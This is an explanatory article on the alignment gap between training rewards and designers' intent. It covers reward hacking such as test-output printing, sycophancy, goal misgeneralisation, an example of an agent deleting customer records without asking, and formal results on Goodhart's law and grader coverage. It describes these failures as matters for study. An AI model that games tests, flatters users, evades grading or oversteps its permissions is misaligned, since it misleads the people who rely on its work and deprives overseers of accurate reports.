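# The alignment gap in transformer and reinforcement-learning agents: how narrow training objectives depart from what people intend

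## How agents are trained, and three places where intent can be lost

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents run on large language models, which are neural networks of a type called the transformer. Developers train these networks first on text and then by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a numerical score, the reward, determines which behaviour becomes more frequent. The alignment gap is the difference between what an agent's behaviour achieves and what its designers intended. It arises because training needs something measurable, such as a passed test or a favourable rating, while the people who set the work have wider aims and unwritten limits in mind.

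The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which the AI company OpenAI tested reinforcement learning in 2016. Most people would say that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

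The learning algorithm raised the score as designed, and the failure came from assuming that a high score meant a finished race.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A transformer works on tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. In pre-training, developers run the network over a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The only goal they specify at this stage is accurate prediction.

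The network's context window is the text it can take into account at once. For each input, a mechanism called attention computes how much each earlier position in the window should influence the next prediction. The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, so an event early in a run can affect a later action only if some trace of it is in the window or in a file that the agent reads back in.

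A second program, the scaffold, turns the model into an agent. It adds a description of some tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, to the context. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. Fixing a bug in a large program can take hundreds of rounds of this loop. By the end, a 200-word instruction may be followed by 200,000 words of file listings and error messages.

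### What reinforcement learning adds

A pre-trained model imitates its source text. Developers can improve it by training it on demonstrations of good answers, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) points out that good demonstrations are hard to collect in quantity, and that people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. Reinforcement learning uses those judgements to train the model.

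At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action, or to probabilities over possible actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

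Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. For a language model, the state is every token so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network. In an agent, the state also includes the results of tool calls. The reward is typically zero until the attempt ends, when a grader scores the whole attempt.

The score can come from human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, so that the numbers predict the choices:

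$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73 percent of comparisons. The reward model then replaces the raters in scoring attempts that no person reads. It captures the raters' choices, including their errors and their tendency to favor a confident tone. In a common variant, another language model does the rating.

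For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can provide the reward. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer, or if the code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise.

The clearest example of how a score changes the network is the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1-Zero model. The model generates a group of attempts at each prompt, often about eight. The algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes tokens from attempts with a positive result more probable and tokens from the others less probable. Suppose that two attempts out of eight pass the tests. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. If one passing attempt repaired the fault and the other recognised the test's input and printed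 the expected output, both still count as +1.73. The update makes both kinds of attempt more likely, because the algorithm receives only their test results.

Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the pre-trained model. Without it, according to Murphy, the policy can overfit to the reward. The penalty limits how far training can move the policy in any direction, whether the change fixes the policy's behavior or exploits a flaw in the reward.

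### Intended objective, proxy reward and policy

The intended objective, $r^*$, is what the designers or users want, including the limits they never wrote down. The proxy reward, $r$, is the signal that training increases instead. Training produces the policy, $\pi$. Singha (2026) uses the same division in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* and says that reward hacking occurs where the proxy reward for an action in a given state is far higher than the true reward. In the boat race, $r^*$ rewards a quick finish, $r$ counts points, and $\pi$ circles the lagoon.

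Writing $r^*$ as a symbol makes it look more definite than it is. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe that a user has only an implicit understanding of the task objective. They also set aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine conflicting preferences. It is safest to read $r^*$ as shorthand for the judgment the designers would make if they could see everything the agent did and its consequences.

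Sometimes $r$ and $r^*$ coincide. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where any proof that a sound checker accepts is what the user wanted. They contrast this with code that passes every supplied test but still has a bug on an untested input.

More tests would help with such code, but the number of situations grows faster than any list of tests. A computer system described by 30 yes/no facts that can vary independently, such as whether last night's backup finished or whether a certain account can write to the database, has $2^{30}$, or 1,073,741,824, possible states. Checking one state every second would take 34 years, and a thirty-first fact would double that. The set of all situations an agent could be in is called its state space. When the state space is a product of many smaller sets, exact methods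 for finding the best policy become unworkable, a problem Murphy calls by its usual name, the curse of dimensionality. For a transformer agent the state is text, so the number of states is even larger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion sequences of just two tokens.

With those billion combinations, coverage (the share of situations that training and grading check) will be tiny. In almost all situations, good behaviour therefore depends on the network generalising as the designers intended. The large count alone does not mean that an agent will misbehave, because most of the combinations differ in ways that don't matter to the task, and neural networks are useful because they apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones.

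### Three gaps

*The outer gap* lies between the intended objective and the proxy reward. The boat race belongs here. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains it as a fault of reward shaping, the practice of paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal as well as for the goal itself. Points for targets were meant to lead along the course, and they changed which policy was best. There is a known safe form of shaping. If $\Phi(s)$ rates how promising a state is, designers can pay

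$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Added up along a path, the intermediate terms cancel. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that returned to its starting state would have earned exactly nothing from the circle. But this repair needs a correct reward for the final result to begin with, and for most work that people give to agents there is none.

A more familiar case of the outer gap is sycophancy, where an assistant tells users what they want to hear. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) explains that if raters have trouble telling a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model gives user satisfaction more weight than the designers would. Training then pushes the assistant too far toward pleasing users. The AI company Anthropic lists sycophancy, along with the boat race, as an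 example of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking.

A sycophantic answer can look like a factual error. Asking the same question without revealing the user's opinion can help tell them apart. If the model now answers correctly, it did not lack the fact. It was also doing well at the task as graded, since the pleasing answer gets a high rating, just as the boat beat human players on points. An outer gap typically produces a good score but a bad result, while an agent that merely lacks skill tends to do badly on both.

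*The inner gap* is the difference between the proxy reward and the goal the policy has learned. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that learns to walk through mazes to a door. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is what the designers want. But the door is red in every training maze, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and training cannot favour one over the other. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or reliably go to the red objects.

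The second outcome illustrates Hubinger and colleagues' point that an agent's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". The reward function is not at fault, since it would give no reward for reaching a red object. Lack of skill does not explain the behaviour either, because a clumsy agent would wander or get stuck, while this one navigates well to the wrong place. A factual error would also look different. An agent with an outdated map would walk to where the door used to be, and correcting the map would fix the problem. The red-door maze is a thought experiment, but later researchers built similar environments and trained agents in them to study what they called goal misgeneralisation.

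Hubinger and colleagues define this gap for mesa-optimisers, which are networks that themselves search among possible plans or outputs using some internal criterion. The inner problem, in their sense, is a mismatch between that criterion and the training objective. Whether a network contains such a search depends on its internal structure and can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Most evidence about current agents concerns behaviour, so when applied to that evidence, "learned goal" has to mean something weaker, the objective that best describes what the agent does across many situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective.

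The other complication is that the border between the inner and outer gaps depends on what counts as the proxy. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua include the training data. Their example is a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields that fails on cows on sand, and they would call that a faulty proxy. Anyone who counts only the reward function would put this failure under the inner gap, with the blue door example. The disagreement is about terminology, and wider training data is an obvious thing to try in either case.

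*The in-run gap* is the difference between an instruction that the agent restated correctly at the start of a run and what it does later in that run. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a server, and to ask before deleting anything from a folder of customer records. The agent repeats the rule in its first message and stops twice to ask. Three hundred tool calls later, with many warnings about a full disk in its context, it deletes the folder without asking.

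The weights were the same at both moments, and only the context had changed. The instruction may have fallen outside the window, or a summary of the earlier steps may have left it out. Murphy notes that any policy that works from a fixed number of recent observations cannot capture dependencies that reach further back. The instruction may also still be in the window but have less influence on the next action than the recent text does. Studies of long runs provide separate evidence for this last possibility.

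The agent followed the rule earlier in the same run, so inability is an unlikely explanation. A factual error is still possible and has to be checked. If a log had wrongly labelled the folder as temporary copies, the agent would have acted on false information even though the rule still influenced it. One useful test is to restart the run from just before the deletion, with the instruction repeated at the end of the context. If the agent now asks first, it probably deleted the folder because the instruction had lost its influence.

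The in-run gap is plausibly a consequence of the other two. If graders had checked whether the agent was still following the rules at step 300, and training had included enough runs of that length, the folder might have survived. The in-run gap is still worth treating separately because people detect it by comparing early and late behaviour within a run, and can sometimes close it by changing the context, without retraining the agent.

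### From Wiener to the outer and inner problems

This worry predates transformer and reinforcement-learning agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had seen programs that learned to beat their own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a similar machine learning to wage war from war games. If the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. He also described a bottle factory, set to maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns to stop it. He wrote that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Leike and colleagues trace the theme back further,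 to Isaac Asimov's robot stories of 1942, and date its first formal treatment to work by Dewey in 2011. In 2018 they posed the agent alignment problem as the technical question of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. They proposed learning the reward from user feedback, which addresses the gap between the reward and those intentions, but they also listed failures that could persist even with a correct reward. Hubinger and colleagues took up those failures in 2019 and gave the two problems their present names. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the programmers' intentions, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and the objective inside the learned system.

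### Several meanings of "alignment gap"

Researchers have attached the phrase, and close relatives of it, to quantities that do not measure the same thing.

Singha defines the alignment gap as the absolute difference between observed return and true return. Singha's simplest experiment places an agent on a small grid with a trap square that gives a reward even though entering it works against the real task. An ordinary learning agent reached an observed return of 57.8 and a true return of −19.8, a gap of 77.6. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 for a method designed to avoid the trap, but the average returns given for that method, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Measuring the gap also requires knowing the true reward, which was possible here because the grid was artificial.

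Wang and Huang use "alignment gap" for a weight, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, that expresses how far an agent's behaviour is driven by the grading signal rather than by the objective of the person it works for. They propose to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. A high $\lambda$ indicates that the agent is vulnerable to bad grading, though it would do no harm if the grader were perfect.

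Leike and colleagues define the "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that an ideal observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues describe the inner problem as one kind of reward-result gap. The term also covers incompetence, as when an agent explored too little or stopped learning too early. It does not cover the outer gap. The boat agent, for example, would show almost no reward-result gap, because its behaviour fitted its reward very well.

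Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a "mis-alignment gap" as the average violation of all the requirements that express the designers' intention, minus the average violation of the requirements used in training. A system that violated both sets equally would have a gap of zero, so they note that a small gap is reassuring only when the system also meets the training requirements.

From here on, unless noted otherwise, "alignment gap" means the difference between what an agent's behaviour achieves and what its designers intended. Unlike Singha's measure, this definition does not require the intention to be expressible as a number. It also covers ordinary failure, so a case counts as evidence about alignment only after someone has checked that the agent had the skill and the facts to do what its designers wanted.

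## Proofs about optimising an incomplete measure

The boat that circled a lagoon for points is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law began as a remark about monetary policy in 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

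Goodhart's law does not explain the collapse or estimate its size. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when raising the proxy does nothing for the goal, because something else was driving both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to score length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, adversaries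 try to game the chosen proxy, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, and a trained policy can itself be the adversary.

The damage from the regressional kind depends on how often the measure is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved a version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Majka and El-Mhamdi extended it. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. To represent optimisation, they keep only cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$, then raise $m$.

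Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and that $a$ is larger than $b$. For large $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and no covariance, every three extra points on the measure bring two extra points on the goal. As the threshold rises, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the cases that pass it falls towards zero, so the measure no longer distinguishes good cases from better ones, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of the law.

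The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error. Further optimisation becomes useless if the error is independent of a light-tailed goal, and harmful if large errors tend to accompany poor results. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the average value of the goal is 1 before any selection and then falls roughly as $1/m^2$ as the selection threshold $m$ rises, reaching about 0.0001 at $m = 100$. They list measuring error tails in real applications as future work, so for most rewards now in use nobody can say which of these cases applies.

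### Comparing policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to improve along any path that training might take. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

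In words, a change of policy can raise one return and lower the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because it and the owner never rank any two of the eight possible sets of cleaned rooms in opposite orders. Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on how large they are. Rewarding every room equally is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together are then worth less than the kitchen alone.

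The safe-looking proxy fails once the robot may choose at random. Take three policies and one mixture:

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean all three rooms | 2 | 3 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean all three with probability 5/12, otherwise nothing | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Both rewards rank the first three policies in the same order. But going from the mixture to "attic only" raises the proxy return from 0.83 to 1 and lowers the true return from 1.25 to 1.

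The figure of 5/12 comes from the general proof, which assumes two unhackable rewards, neither of them trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same return). Some policy is best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. These two can be mixed in any proportion, and every other policy matches one mixture on proxy return and one, possibly different, on true return. "Attic only" matches the half-and-half mixture on the proxy and the one-third mixture on true return. Whenever the two proportions differ, a mixture halfway between them (here 5/12) produces a reversal. If the pair is unhackable, the proportions must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

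A pair of rewards is therefore unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one reward is trivial or the two are equivalent. The mixing argument covers policies that make one random choice at the start and keep to it. Skalse and colleagues give a separate proof for policies that randomise afresh at each step. Their result still holds when the policies are restricted to those that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. For any finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. This exception gives little reassurance about language models, because they draw every token from a continuously adjustable set of probabilities.

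The definition is strict. It counts a reversal of any size, however unlikely training is to pass through it, and it treats both directions alike. A proxy for dishwashing is hackable if some policy washes dishes badly and solves climate change, but nobody needs to worry that a robot will find that policy. In the table, training that kept raising the proxy return would eventually have the robot clean at least the attic and the bedroom, for a true return of 2 or more, so the harm would be temporary. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that raising an imperfect proxy never lowers the true return, but it does not show how often this will happen.

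### Employees with several duties

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents an economic model that predicts which way employees' behaviour will shift when their employer can measure only some of their duties. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression, and drill what the tests covered instead.

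One of their propositions concerns a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose care cannot. If the job is worthless to the homeowner without care, then among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance, the best one pays only the fixed sum, with no bonus for punctuality. The result assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the idea to AI rewards. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed, but it is difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so they may do better to reward speed less strongly than they could.

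Wang and Huang turned this into a formal model of a trained agent. The quality of the agent's work has $N$ dimensions, and the grader covers $K$ of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort, $B$, and puts $e_i$ of it into dimension $i$. This produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The designers give dimension $i$ weight $w_i$, and the grader gives each dimension it covers a weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if it were maximising $\sum_i \tilde w_i\, g_i(e_i)$, with effective weights

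$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is graded} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the agent would follow the designers' intent exactly, and at $\lambda = 1$ it would follow only the grader. The proof that any value in between distorts the work has four steps:

1. Divide each effective weight by the intended weight. For ungraded dimensions the ratio is $1-\lambda$. For graded ones it is $1-\lambda+\lambda r_i/w_i$, which is larger.
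2. At the agent's best split, a little more effort must bring the same weighted gain in every dimension. Otherwise moving effort from one to another would raise the total.
3. Suppose an ungraded dimension received more effort than the designers would have chosen. Diminishing returns would make the gain from further effort there unusually low, and the gain in every other dimension would have to be equally low. Since no dimension has a smaller ratio than the ungraded ones, every dimension would then receive more effort than the designers would have chosen. The total would exceed $B$, which is impossible.
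4. Ungraded dimensions therefore lose effort to graded ones. The designers' best split is unique, so any other split is worth less to them.

The proof needs at least one graded dimension, because if the grader covers nothing, all the ratios are equal and the agent splits its effort as the designers would.

For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $B = 1$. Quality is the square root of effort, so the agent's effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its effective weight. An equal split of effort gives the highest value, $2\sqrt{0.5} = 1.414$. Now suppose the grader covers only the first dimension, with $r_1 = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the effective weights are 1 and 0.5, so effort splits 0.8 to 0.2 and the value is $\sqrt{0.8}+\sqrt{0.2} = 1.342$, about 5 percent below the highest. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the effective weights are 1 and 0.1,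 effort splits 0.99 to 0.01, and the value is about 23 percent below the highest.

Even an agent that ignored the second dimension completely would lose only 29 percent, because in this model the two qualities add up and the graded one is valuable by itself. The loss is much greater when one quality is useless without the other, as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor. If value depended on the product of the two qualities, the 0.99 to 0.01 split would lose about 80 percent of the achievable value.

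Wang and Huang propose using the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ as a "distortion index" that developers could compute before deployment. For dimensions that are equally valuable and equally hard to improve, the index correctly ranks them by how much effort they will receive. They also claim that a graded dimension receives too little effort whenever the grader weights it less than the designers do, but this fails in the two-dimension case. With $r_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first dimension gets 69 percent of the effort instead of half, because the grader gives the other dimension no credit.

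### Why more tools mean thinner coverage

Wang and Huang's second main result concerns agents with many tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses the tool correctly) and that some fraction $\alpha$ of all pairs of tools adds another (whether the agent passes the right output from one to the other). With $T$ tools,

$$N(T) \geq T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

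The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. If the budget for building checks grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions covered tends to zero. With half of all pairs interacting and two checks per tool, the limits are:

| Tools | Dimensions, at least | Checks | Coverage, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 32.5 | 20 | 62% |
| 100 | 2,575 | 200 | 8% |

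The algebra is sound, but the result depends on $\alpha$ staying constant as tools accumulate. Wang and Huang defend a positive $\alpha$ by arguing that a multi-tool agent would be pointless if its tools never interacted. That rules out an $\alpha$ of zero, but $\alpha$ could still shrink as tools are added, since some pairs, such as a calendar and a compiler, rarely interact. If every tool interacted with only four others, there would be three dimensions per tool, and two checks per tool would cover two-thirds of them regardless of the number of tools. Real toolsets probably fall between this case and a constant $\alpha$, but nobody appears to have measured where. A single check can also cover many pairs, as a test for customer data leaving the network would. However, the model counts only pairs, and some faults may appear only when three or more tools are used in a particular order.

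Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one grader could score the whole run. They answer that a single score covers one dimension, whatever it combines. This seems too quick, because a single score that added up all $N$ qualities with the designers' own weights would cause no distortion in their model. The difficulty is getting the weights right, whether there is one score or many. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a related problem in which a grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. They offer this as part of a hypothesis about why reward hacking occurs, not as a theorem.

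Lower coverage also does not always cause greater harm. Wang and Huang cite their first result for the claim that distortion eventually exceeds any given level as tools are added, but that result shows only that some distortion exists. In the square-root example, extended to many equally valuable dimensions with $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is about 4 percent at 62 percent coverage and 3 percent at 8 percent coverage if the grader gives each covered dimension the same weight as the designers do, because a grader that covers little also distorts little. If the grader's total weight instead stays fixed as it covers fewer dimensions, the loss rises from 7 percent to 50 percent. The second assumption may be closer to practice, since methods like DeepSeek's rescale every group of scores to the same spread, however little the scores measure.

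The other assumption to test is that the agent has a fixed stock of effort. For a language model, this can naturally be read as the limited number of tokens it can use on a task. But much good work improves graded and ungraded qualities together. An agent that reads a program carefully before changing it is more likely to pass the tests and to avoid faults that the tests miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat interchangeable effort as a special case, and show that when two duties make each other easier, there is more reason to reward the measurable one. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion, but argue that some remains as long as the links are imperfect.

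Not every hack consists of shifting effort between qualities, either. An agent that prints the expected test output has found a different way to pass, and a larger budget would not necessarily help. Wang and Huang reply that an agent need not literally divide up effort, as long as its behaviour is consistent with the model. For future work, they suggest varying the budget and how much of it each quality requires, then checking whether the agent's choices are consistent with one another, as economists do with consumers.

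The results above assume a fixed grader. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work hard to grade than by doing the work better, which would be adversarial Goodhart. Improvements to the grader might then not keep up with the agent. Wang and Huang acknowledge that their argument for this conjecture is only partial.

### Feedback that is biased in some contexts

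A grader can also measure the right dimension incorrectly. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies human comparisons that are biased on some prompts. Its main theorem is much narrower than its subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", suggests.

Prompts arrive at random, and a share $\alpha$ of them are hard. There are two possible worlds, which agree about the rewards for easy prompts and disagree about hard ones. A learner may request up to $n$ comparisons and must then produce a policy without being told which world it is in. On easy prompts the comparisons are coin flips. On hard prompts they lean by an amount $\varepsilon$, in opposite directions in the two worlds. Let $\gamma$ be the value lost on hard prompts by using the best policy for the wrong world. Then for any learner, in at least one of the worlds, the expected loss is at least

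$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The proof bounds how much the records of comparisons from the two worlds can differ. Only comparisons on hard prompts add to the difference, each by at most $\kappa$. While the total is small, no statistical test can reliably tell the worlds apart, and a wrong guess results in a loss of $\gamma$.

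If 5 percent of prompts are hard and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the minimum loss is a sixth of $\gamma$ after 100 comparisons and 0.4 percent of $\gamma$ after 1,000, and it continues to fall towards zero. The theorem therefore shows that some loss is unavoidable when there are too few informative comparisons, but not that the loss persists as comparisons accumulate.

Gaikwad's second theorem assumes that the learner has a flag marking the hard prompts. In the same example, about 4,600 comparisons are then enough to reduce the expected loss to 1 percent of $\gamma$. The first theorem shows only that a learner without the flag cannot match this with fewer than about 800 comparisons, so the two theorems together do not establish that the flag reduces the number of comparisons needed. The paper also specifies simulations but has placeholders where their figures would go.

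A slip in the definitions points to a more serious problem. Gaikwad defines the bias by how often raters favour the truly better answer, which is 60 percent of the time in one world and 40 percent in the other when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But if the better of two answers also differs between the worlds, these differences cancel and raters make identical choices in both, whereas the proofs require the choices to differ. Under the literal definition, no number of comparisons could separate the worlds, and with two answers and mirrored rewards any policy would lose at least half of $\gamma$ in one of them. A flag would not help either, because it marks where the bias is but not its direction. Sycophancy can have this structure, since raters who mistake pleasing answers for correct ones may make the same choices as raters whose users really are best served by those answers. Telling the two cases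 apart requires evidence from outside the ratings.

### Errors that do no harm, or help

The results so far might suggest that designers should always bring the reward as close to the truth as they can. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this is not always the best policy. They study policy gradient methods, the family to which DeepSeek's algorithm belongs. In their simplest setting, training changes the score that determines an output's probability at a rate of

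$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the current average reward. A common output that is slightly better than average can therefore gain ground much faster than a rare one that is excellent.

Shang and colleagues' toy case has one best output with reward 1, one mediocre output with reward 0.8, and many bad ones with reward −1. Suppose the best output starts with probability 0.01 and the mediocre one with 0.30. The average reward is then −0.44, so the upward push is 0.0144 on the best output's probability and 0.372 on the mediocre one's, about 26 times as much. Training shifts probability to the mediocre output and stalls there. If designers wrongly give the mediocre output −1 as well, the push on it turns slightly negative and the best output's probability rises at once. They prove that the time saved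 by this error grows without limit as the best output's starting probability approaches zero.

Other errors make almost no difference. If an output's wrong reward is still below the current average, training generally doesn't make that output more likely, so the error does little harm unless the output was actually the best one. A wrong reward also has little effect if the policy almost never produces the output. This second guarantee only holds if the output's starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so a very rare hack that is harmless in a short run may do harm in a longer one.

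Shang and colleagues proved these results for a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact knowledge of the gradient, then looked for the same effects in language models. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could lead it to learn both. In some cases, though, half credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and tested whether ignoring errors that were probably harmless better predicted which reward model would work best. It usually did, but the correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

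The toy case also shows that training on a hackable reward is not always harmful. The reward that puts the mediocre output at −1 is hackable with respect to the true reward because it scores a mixture of 10 percent best and 90 percent bad outputs above the mediocre output, although the mixture's true return is −0.8 and the mediocre output's is 0.8. Yet training on this reward reaches the best output sooner than training on the true reward. Whether a flaw in a reward does damage depends on what the policy already tends to do and how the algorithm changes it, and Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability includes neither.

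## Proofs about large state spaces

Many flaws in a reward go unnoticed because nobody checked it in the situations where they matter. Wang and Huang counted the dimensions of quality that a grader leaves out, and a similar shortage affects situations. If a state occurs with probability $p$ at each draw, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

Suppose that once in a million actions an agent is about to free disk space on a server whose last backup silently failed. A training set of 100,000 sampled actions has a 90 percent chance of containing no such case, and developers would need about 3 million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Over 100 million actions in deployment, copies of the agent will encounter the case about 100 times.

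Rare states also add up. With 1,000 different hazards, each this rare, the training set contains about 100 hazardous cases, but about 905 of the hazards never appear in it. In use, the agents meet about 100,000 hazardous cases, roughly nine in ten of a type absent from training. An agent that handled every one of them badly would still act well 99.9 percent of the time, so its average score would hardly change.

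The formula assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the agent's later work. Developers who suspect a hazard can stage it, however rarely it occurs naturally. An agent may also correctly handle a state that training missed, since it may have learned from other cases to check backups before deleting anything.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps

An optimiser reaches some rare states much more often than an agent moving at random would, because options with little data behind them are the most likely to look good by mistake.

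Suppose developers estimate the value of 1,000 options. Nine hundred are worth 0.5 each, and their estimates have a typical error of 0.1 because data on them are plentiful. The other hundred are worth nothing, and their estimates have a typical error of 1 because data are scarce. If the errors follow bell curves, the highest estimate is about 0.8 among the nine hundred and about 2.5 among the hundred. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore almost always yields a worthless one, while choosing at random yields 0.45 on average.

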